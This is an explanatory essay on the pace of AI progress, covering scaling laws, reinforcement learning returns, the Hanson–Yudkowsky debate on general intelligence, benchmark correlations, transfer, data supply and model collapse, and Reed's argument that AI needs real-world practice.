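In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that people have mistaken a regular trend for an efficient one, and that the scaling laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling". In OpenAI's scaling graphs from 2020, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much computing. This halves the whole loss, so it is not directly comparable with the factor of 50 for halving the part above the floor.

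Ord thinks better algorithms do not change this. If they cut the computing needed for every level of accuracy to a third, each level still takes the same multiple of the computing needed for the one before.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning scales even worse. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which he wrote in November 2025, compares two graphs from the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A graph for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, has a similar slope.

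Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining computing as the last. Researchers estimate that such a jump improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times as much computing per answer. From this, Ord calculates that the computing used for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to produce the same improvement.

The early gains were still cheap because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as seemed to be the case for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that a further millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity. That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn computing into better answers, and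 users would pay for it with every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this rests on a few points from one company's graphs. It also disputes that algorithms don't change the slope. In a published comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Gundlach and colleagues similarly measured a growing advantage for the transformer over the LSTM in pretraining. Both results come from models much smaller than today's, but they are evidence against treating the exponent as fixed.

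### Small falls in error and falling prices

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with as much computing as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 3% below Gopher's, or just over 1% with the corrected numbers. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. That was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher's score and meant almost a fifth fewer wrong answers.

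The contrast is smaller if we leave out the floor, the level of loss that no model can get below. The loss above that floor fell by 14% to 19%, depending on the version of the formula. That is close to the fall in wrong answers, though we can't conclude from one exam that the two always change together.

Small improvements can matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how halving a small error rate can make a mostly useless system useful. Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than loss does.

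The other reply to Ord is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

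Other measures show prices falling more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used prices for 3,208 models and found that the price per token, adjusted for quality, only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including buyers who pay for better models. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones, since these models tend to be more brittle in other uses.

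These prices are for using a model, not for training a better one. The two costs overlap in reinforcement learning, where much of the cost comes from running the model on practice problems. For training in general, the growth of effective compute is a better guide than these prices. The table shows how long a large gain would take if each rate continued.

| What changes | Rate per year | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
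|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token, adjusted for quality | 2× | about 9 to 10 years | about 19 years |
| Computing cost of a fixed workload, from better hardware and algorithms | 4× | 5 years | 10 years |
| Effective compute, with spending still growing | 10× | 3 years | 6 years |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 13× | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |

A required thousandfold increase in computing therefore need not take decades. Even Ord's millionfold increase might take about ten years with no growth in spending, if better algorithms help reinforcement learning as much as they help other training.

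But exponential growth in inputs cannot last, as Ord points out in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that figure is growing about fourfold a year. After three more years at that pace, Anthropic would be spending roughly $2.5 trillion a year, around the size of Italy's economy. If spending levels off before then, a thousandfold gain would take about five years instead of three, and longer if better algorithms become harder to find.

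## Whether intelligence is one general method or many separate skills

How much ability developers get for their money depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If most abilities come from one general method, a developer who improves that method improves them all at once, instead of paying for each skill separately. Researchers argued about this well before today's language models existed, so we can now check some of their predictions.

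### The case for many parts

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on a shared blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks. They later argued the same point in person in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Hanson distinguishes a mind's architecture (its few most important design features) from its content (the many small things it knows and can do). He thinks a mind, like a city, is useful mainly for what it has accumulated. New York has badly placed roads and subways, but few people would leave it for an empty city with a better layout. Hanson therefore thinks no single discovery is likely to transform a mind.

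Hanson's evidence comes from economics and the history of AI. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and intelligence covers practically every mental task, so it should need a great many such improvements. Hanson also thought well of Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Lenat believed AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little to begin with.

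François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that no intelligence is truly general because every mind suits a particular body, culture and setting. In his example, a newborn human brain inside an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands. He added that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence, and that people with very high IQs do not have correspondingly great power over the world. He concluded that a better artificial brain would achieve little unless its body and surroundings improved too.

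Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames AI's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment partly on our limited understanding of how complex intelligence is. Mitchell describes several fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, including the belief that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that any success at a particular task is a step towards general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. If we call this "reading", we may assume that the program does what a human reader does.

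This warning is still useful, but one of Mitchell's examples is now outdated. The year before ChatGPT appeared, Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that no mathematics can adequately model a mind. In their view, the brain and body form a complex system that keeps changing its own parts and rules as it interacts with its surroundings. Data from its past therefore do not represent its future, so neither machine learning nor hand-written equations can model it adequately.

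But developers only need a system that does the same work as the mind, not a model of the mind. In *There Is No General AI* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith also argued that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine through conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and after five-minute conversations the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A longer conversation would be harder, but a machine can evidently imitate a good deal of human conversation even though nobody has a mathematical model of the speaker.

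### The case for a simple core

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and argues that programmers should therefore stop trying to write those contents into AI systems. He thinks they should instead build general methods, mainly search and learning, that can discover the complexity as computing gets cheaper.

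Sutton's evidence is that in four areas of AI, built-in human knowledge helped at first and later held progress back. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers designed edge detectors by hand until neural networks learned to do better.

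All these fields had either a clear score or plenty of examples, so the general methods had something to learn from. Language models fit the lesson only partly, because the text they learn from already contains human knowledge. Sutton made this point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have mostly the same brain areas as people and share about 95% of our genetic material, yet only people have walked on the Moon. Evolution never selected anyone for building rockets, so he concludes that the change that made rockets possible must have been general. Hanson replies that the change was culture. He argues that language let people preserve knowledge that had previously died with its owner, and that once there was enough of it, it kept growing.

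Hanson's account fits the timing better. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and people have farmed for only about the last 12,000, so most of the gap in achievement arose without any large change in the brain. But culture needs a brain that can absorb it. Around 1950, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Hanson says chimpanzees fail to fit into human society because they are undomesticated, but Viki's case suggests that they also lack some ability to learn. A fairly small biological change may have produced a much better learner, which then needed thousands of generations to accumulate knowledge.

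Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which uses coin tosses to show that generality comes in degrees. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. A rule named after the mathematician Laplace works for a coin with any bias. After M heads and N tails, it estimates

chance of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

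After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a chance of heads of 151/227, or about 67%. The rule needs a couple of hundred tosses to match the specialised program on that program's own coin. A person is more general still, and would notice if a sequence kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of the three could cope with every possible world, but the rule copes with more worlds than the specialised program does, and a person copes with more than the rule.

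The same reply accepts that Chollet's octopus example shows a mind needs some experience of its body and surroundings, but argues that the pace of progress depends on how much it needs. A mind that mastered an octopus's body in three days would hardly be held back. The reply also argues that there was no selection pressure to encode in genes what every child could count on finding nearby, so isolated children's need for company doesn't show how much information culture has to supply.

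So far, AI has often needed a great deal of experience to learn a skill. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, uses the example of AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even if a professional player needed 23 years of play, a deliberate overestimate, people would learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. The post concludes that a collection of skills, however large, is not general intelligence, because general intelligence means learning quickly when circumstances change.

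This objection is serious when practice is slow or dangerous, but it matters less for computer games, since developers can run thousands of games at once. The post also argues that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that argument out of date.

### What the genome limits

Some advocates of a simple core argue that the inborn design of the mind has to be fairly small because it fits in our DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries at most two bits of information, and there are eight bits in a byte:

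3.1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes.

The human genome holds 775 megabytes for the whole body, and much of it probably has no function. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only 8.2% of the genome, or about 64 megabytes. The adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify them one by one and have to supply rules for how the brain grows and learns. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the parameters it produces.

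The calculation supports Sutton's advice, because it shows that nobody has to write out the contents of an adult mind to create one. But it is weak evidence that intelligence has a simple core. At 50 bytes a line, 64 megabytes is over a million lines of computer code, which is enough for hundreds of specialised circuits. A short design may also be hard to find. There are 2^800 possible 100-byte programs, and animals with nervous systems have been evolving for more than 500 million years.

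Evolution found, among other things, a set of reward signals. Hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure in company steer a child towards experiences worth learning from. These signals may take up little space in the genome, but developers who want an AI to learn as a child does must find their own equivalents, and an AI trained on a badly chosen reward will learn the wrong thing.

The limit also applies only to what is inborn. Yudkowsky offered babies as an example of a good architecture fed with raw data. Hanson replied that babies are born with knowledge about what deserves attention, and that adults then teach them explicitly. An adult engineer relies on mathematics, language and professional habits that are not in the genome. AI has to match the engineer, so it needs a source for these as well as a good learning method.

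### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (their word for a sudden takeoff) compares the two men's predictions with what happened and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would fail as a route to general AI. Cyc's database now holds about 25 million hand-written statements, but language models far surpass Cyc without using them.

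Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that developers would share improvements. Developers now use the transformer for text, images and speech, so a better transformer helps with all of them. Yudkowsky had expected rival systems to be too different to share improvements. Most of the progress in AI since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power, whereas Yudkowsky guessed that, with the right program, a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

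Hanson and Yudkowsky can both claim to have been partly right about content. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader sides with Hanson because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating human experts. But those systems learned that expertise from existing human writing through a single training rule, to predict the next piece of text, rather than having people enter it by hand. Yudkowsky had argued in 2011 that Hanson needed to rule out this kind of "master trick" for learning content faster.

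DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used no human content, not even records of human games, and played Go at a superhuman level after three days of practice against itself. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) treats this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because centuries of accumulated Go knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could produce its own content, and nobody can do the same for medicine or diplomacy. Computer science also has many simple methods that beat people at one task, such as sorting a list, and these never added up to general intelligence.

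Someone can believe that intelligence has a simple core without believing that developers have already found it. In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky called the language model GPT-3 some evidence in favor of people who had expected scaling to work. But he was not persuaded that the same design would match a person even with 300 trillion parameters, more than 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

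### Why scores rise together while abilities stay jagged

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which looks like evidence for a common core. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, relies on this pattern. The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and predicts that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two points above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model two points below it scores 12%.

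This formula assumes that one number can describe a model, so a rising index does not prove that ability is a single thing. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested the assumption in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Across dozens of open models, one underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores on common benchmarks, and three factors explained about 97%.

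Meanwhile, capabilities remain jagged. AI can now prove famous conjectures but still does poorly on METR's tests of judgment.

Both can be true, because a correlation shows that models that are better at one task tend to be better at the other, not that they are equally good at both. Suppose three successive models score 30%, 60% and 90% in mathematics, and 5%, 10% and 15% on a test of judgment. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number ranks the models correctly. But the newest model is excellent at mathematics and poor at judgment, and the gap between its scores is 75 points, up from 25 for the first model.

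Different abilities can be correlated without sharing a mechanism. Yudkowsky counted the correlation between people's mental abilities, which IQ tests measure, as weak evidence that intelligence has a core. Hanson replied that a shared resource, such as some feature of brain chemistry, could produce the same correlation. For AI models, training is a shared resource, because a larger training run gives a model more practice at almost everything. Even if Michaud and colleagues are right that models learn a huge number of separate skills, scores on different tests would still rise together.

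Developers' choices also affect the pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a weaker second factor that set Anthropic's models apart. Relative to their general capability, these models were strong at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes that a foolish mistake on an easy question does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad abilities.

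### Does training in one skill improve others?

Transfer, meaning improvement at tasks a system did not practise, is a better test than correlation. If intelligence is mostly one general method, reinforcement learning on mathematics should also help a model with law or planning, because all of them use the same reasoning. If it is mostly separate skills, the benefit should shrink quickly as tasks become less similar to mathematics, and developers will need a training environment for each kind of work.

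The training method can greatly affect how well a skill transfers to new conditions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets using directions such as "north", then tested it with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct moves from 81% to 92%, while learning by imitating correct answers lowered it to about 1%. In a card game whose rules changed after training, reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 11.5% to 15%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%.

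These tests changed the rules of a familiar task, which is a modest kind of transfer. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They examined more than 20 open models trained to reason, and most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved it in other fields, while imitation often made it worse at them.

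Transfer also depends on what a model already knows. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared six fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised in other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables unless they practised those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes far more mathematics, code and science.

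Reinforcement learning may therefore work largely by drawing out abilities that models already gained in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues found support for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many or more when each had many attempts. Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the training had been too short. After much longer and more varied training, their model solved some kinds of problems that the original model never solved, even with many attempts.

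All these experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so transfer may be better now. In these results, practice clearly carries over to some other tasks, so the skills are not entirely separate. But it carries over best where the model already learned the relevant content in pretraining, so the results don't fit a single general method either.

Limited transfer wouldn't show that AI lacks general intelligence, because people don't transfer skills very well either. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess, music and memory training and found little sign that the training improved unrelated abilities. Human intelligence is general mostly in the sense that people can learn subjects as different as chess and accounting from a modest amount of teaching. Current models are weakest at this kind of learning.

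Even if intelligence has many parts, progress slows only if the missing parts are hard to add. Developers can build many training environments at once, and one model can learn from all of them. The hardest skills to add are those that people have barely recorded and that no program can score. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the examples of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps almost all sessions unrecorded, and factory work on obscure equipment that hardly anyone has filmed.

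## How much AI can learn without acting in the world

The written record is very large but has gaps, such as psychotherapy and obscure factory equipment. Before researchers argued about these gaps, they worried that AI developers would run out of text to train on.

### The supply of text

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. Their revised forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (2024), was later, because carefully filtered web pages had proved about as useful as books and models could be trained on the same text several times before the benefit wore off. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected the largest training runs to need all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

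Steady growth alone could bring training sets to the size of the estimated stock by such dates. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. If training sets grow 2.5 times a year from that size, they will match the whole stock in a little over three years.

Demand for data has grown roughly as forecast. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) say modern pretraining runs use hundreds of trillions of tokens, about as many as the whole estimated stock. They add that companies train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for a fixed training budget.

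But progress in pretraining has sped up instead of stalling. By late November 2026, OpenAI had published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the same figures as evidence that pretraining is not levelling off. But the figures cover only code, and they are weaker evidence about other subjects because developers can make new code to train on more easily than most other text, since they can run it to see whether it works.

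Models can also improve without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### When models learn from model output

The obvious way to get more text is to have models write it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the crudest version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in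 every generation, the models became only slightly worse.

Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency correctly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

If none of the training text states a fact, the next model never learns it and cannot pass it on. Over many generations of models, this removes the long tail of rare facts, which are already the hardest for models to learn.

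No sensible developer would throw away the original text, however. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories in two ways. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the loss kept rising. When they added the output to the earlier data, it did not. They also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler learner, one that fits a straight-line formula to noisy data. If e is the first model's error and every generation produces the same amount of data, the error after n generations is

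replacing the data: e × n

adding to the data: e × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²).

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if the developer replaces the data, and 1.55 times if the developer adds to the data. If the developer keeps adding, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow.

Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but it doesn't teach the model anything new. To do that, a person or program has to select outputs that are better than the model usually produces. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which a model uses extra computing to find a better answer than its immediate one, and the developer trains the next model to give that better answer immediately. The next model can then search from a better starting point. They conclude that a data shortage may slow progress without stopping it, provided developers can scale up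 this way of producing data along with computing.

The loop depends on recognising the better answer. Ding and Wang argue in *Grounded Scaling* (2026) that the world is running out of independent ways to check whether text is true, rather than running out of text. They recommend training AI on commercial platforms, where a payment either clears or doesn't. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so they have an interest in that recommendation. But their diagnosis fits the evidence so far, since synthetic data have worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check.

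### Reed's argument

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the most developed case that AI cannot get the rest of what it needs inside a data centre. Reed is responding to forecasters who expect automated AI research to quickly produce superintelligence in every field. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an isolated AI that improved itself against its own tests would only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

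Reed argues that AI systems become good at the things they get to practise, which is why a model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to work as a lawyer. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which says that one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure noticed in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by fixing failures one at a time at this pace.

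The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had made a similar point five months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). Developers were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this spending was pointless if AI would soon learn on the job as people do, and that if it would not, human-level AI was not close. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable at work when nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job, and then another for a neighbouring laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

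Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach a skill such as using a browser once and share it among all copies of a model. The experiments on transfer showed that practice also improves a model at some tasks it did not practise, so Reed's premise is too strong if it means that every skill needs its own training. The premise is more plausible for work unlike anything in the training data.

Reed next argues that developers have little for models to practise on. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Programming is the main exception, because the finished work is text and programmers have published a lot of it. Reed compares training a model for other jobs to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. When he wrote, Claude could give convincing strategic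 advice about the card game Dominion but was not very good at playing it.

A better learner might need less data, but Reed argues that even a huge gain in sample efficiency achieves nothing when there is no relevant data. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at programming as it is now. He says most other kinds of work are today in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

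An AI has to act in the world to learn facts that nobody has recorded, such as which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. But for most skills, relevant data exist and are merely scarce. A medical student learns a great deal from textbooks before seeing a patient, and then needs fewer patients to become competent. Descriptions and advice could help an AI in the same way, and an AI that learns better would gain more from them.

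Reed doubts that developers could replace the missing practice with simulations, partly because a machine in a data centre cannot tell whether it is improving at a task it has never observed. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Checking work is easier in programming than in most fields, so a simulated restaurant or election campaign would probably mislead an AI more.

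The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no single person or planner has. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and often don't know what they want until they see the product. No simulator, however intelligent, can supply that information, because it doesn't exist until someone offers the product for sale.

Reed concludes from this that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies have used AI across the economy and collected data from that use. He allows for one alternative, in which an AI company builds its own factories and pays workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but that would also be slow and expensive.

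Human entrepreneurs don't know in advance what customers will want either, yet some succeed after a handful of attempts. Hayek's argument shows that an AI would need to try things in a real market, but not that it would need more tries than a person does.

### Does ability wait for adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University draw on the history of technology to reach a conclusion close to Reed's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from adoption. A product improves when people use it, it fails, and the developer corrects the fault, after which people can trust it with a little more. Where a failure could kill someone, as with self-driving cars, the developer has to repeat this cycle slowly. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so outsiders can learn it only by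 working there. On this account, slow adoption delays new abilities as well as the benefits of existing ones.

Patel instead argued in 2025 that adoption was slow because the models were not yet good enough. Skilled immigrants find useful work in a new country almost at once, and firms routinely hire strangers, even though it is hard to tell a good applicant from a bad one. An AI with human abilities would be easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already worked well.

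The two accounts are compatible, because weak products may attract few users and then improve slowly without them. To see which effect is stronger, we would need to compare fields in which results are equally easy to check but use differs. In programming, AI has both automatic tests and millions of users, so we can't tell which matters more. Mathematics is more informative because it has proof checkers and almost no commercial market, yet AI has advanced in it very quickly. An easy, reliable check therefore seems to matter more than wide use, at least where one is available. In fields without such a check, Narayanan and Kapoor's loop may be the only source of feedback.

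### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Even a complete record of human work would leave out concepts that people have not yet formed. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone only rearranges symbols, and that only a being that experiences the physical world can turn it into new ones. Language models inherited concepts such as "force" and "causality" from people who had spent millennia working them out. If Lerchner is right, rapid gains on benchmarks show that AI is mastering human ideas, and progress may slow when it has to go beyond them. Progress would then depend on the pace of laboratory science rather than the pace of computing.

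Genewein and colleagues leave open how much AI can learn without acting in the world. Their main example is a model trained only on science from before Newton, which they doubt could reach general relativity. It would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But it would also lack two centuries of later experiments, and no person alive in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. The example therefore doesn't separate the effect of missing concepts from that of missing observations.

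Newton's own law of gravity makes a cleaner test, because much of the evidence was already in print. In 1619, Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year, T, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at a rate of 4π²r/T². Since T² is proportional to r³,

acceleration ∝ r/r³ = 1/r².

The Sun's pull therefore weakens with the square of the distance. The algebra takes one line, but Kepler could not have written it because he lacked the idea that a planet moving in a circle at constant speed is accelerating. It took about 40 years for Christiaan Huygens and then Newton to work out by how much. If a model trained only on text from before 1650 found this step unaided, that would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier.

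In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) proposes a similar experiment as a measure of general intelligence. An AI would be trained on nothing written after 1700, to see how fast it could work out general relativity. It would have Newton's laws but not the observations made after 1700.

The barrier might also limit individual AI systems but not what they can do together. Genewein and colleagues point out that a very large group of systems, each about as capable as a person, could divide up problems and outperform any human organisation.

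### Practice without customers

Self-play is the best-known evidence against Reed's claim that simulation cannot replace real practice, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, had the exact rules of Go. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind tried something closer to general learning. A program generated a vast number of tasks in small three-dimensional worlds, with different rules and goals, and the training process selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. After training, with its parameters fixed, the agent could work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as people, by experimenting and remembering what happened.

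This result bears on Reed's doubt that automated researchers could design a good method of continual learning in isolation. He thinks they would lack real and varied problems on which to compare methods. Bauer and colleagues trained a fast learner on problems that a program had made up. But those problems were set in worlds with simple physics and clear goals, so we can't tell from the experiment whether made-up problems would also prepare a system to negotiate a contract.

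Simulations tend to leave out faults that occur in real settings. Ding and Wang mention search engines that shuffle their results and shops that list goods they have already sold. If an AI must complete six steps to buy something, and the websites respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, the purchase succeeds on the first attempt only 53% of the time. Developers can add such faults to a simulation, but only after someone has encountered them.

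Simulated people are a possible answer to Hayek. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. Because real people don't answer perfectly consistently, the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched people's first answers 85% as accurately as the people's own second answers did.

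A simulator can evidently predict much of what people think. But the survey mostly asked about opinions people already held, whereas Reed is concerned with how they will react to something new. The simulations also relied on long interviews with the people they imitated, so someone still had to go out and collect data.

### Better data from the same internet

Reed supports his argument with the claim that AI has gained more from better data than from better algorithms. Patel and Han tested this claim for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

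Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times as much computing, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about

12 × 3.7 ≈ 44

over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is well below the factor of 3 in the simple scaling forecast. The difference may be due to the size of the models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. Patel and Han likewise think that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible at all.

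The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. By 2025, researchers were drawing on the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

So Reed appears to be right that data matter more, at least for small models. Patel disputes what Reed concludes from this. Machine-learning researchers with no expertise in other fields improved the data by finding better ways to filter text and produce synthetic text. An AI that could do machine-learning research could do the same without customers or factories. It could also check its work by training small models on different collections of text and comparing the models.

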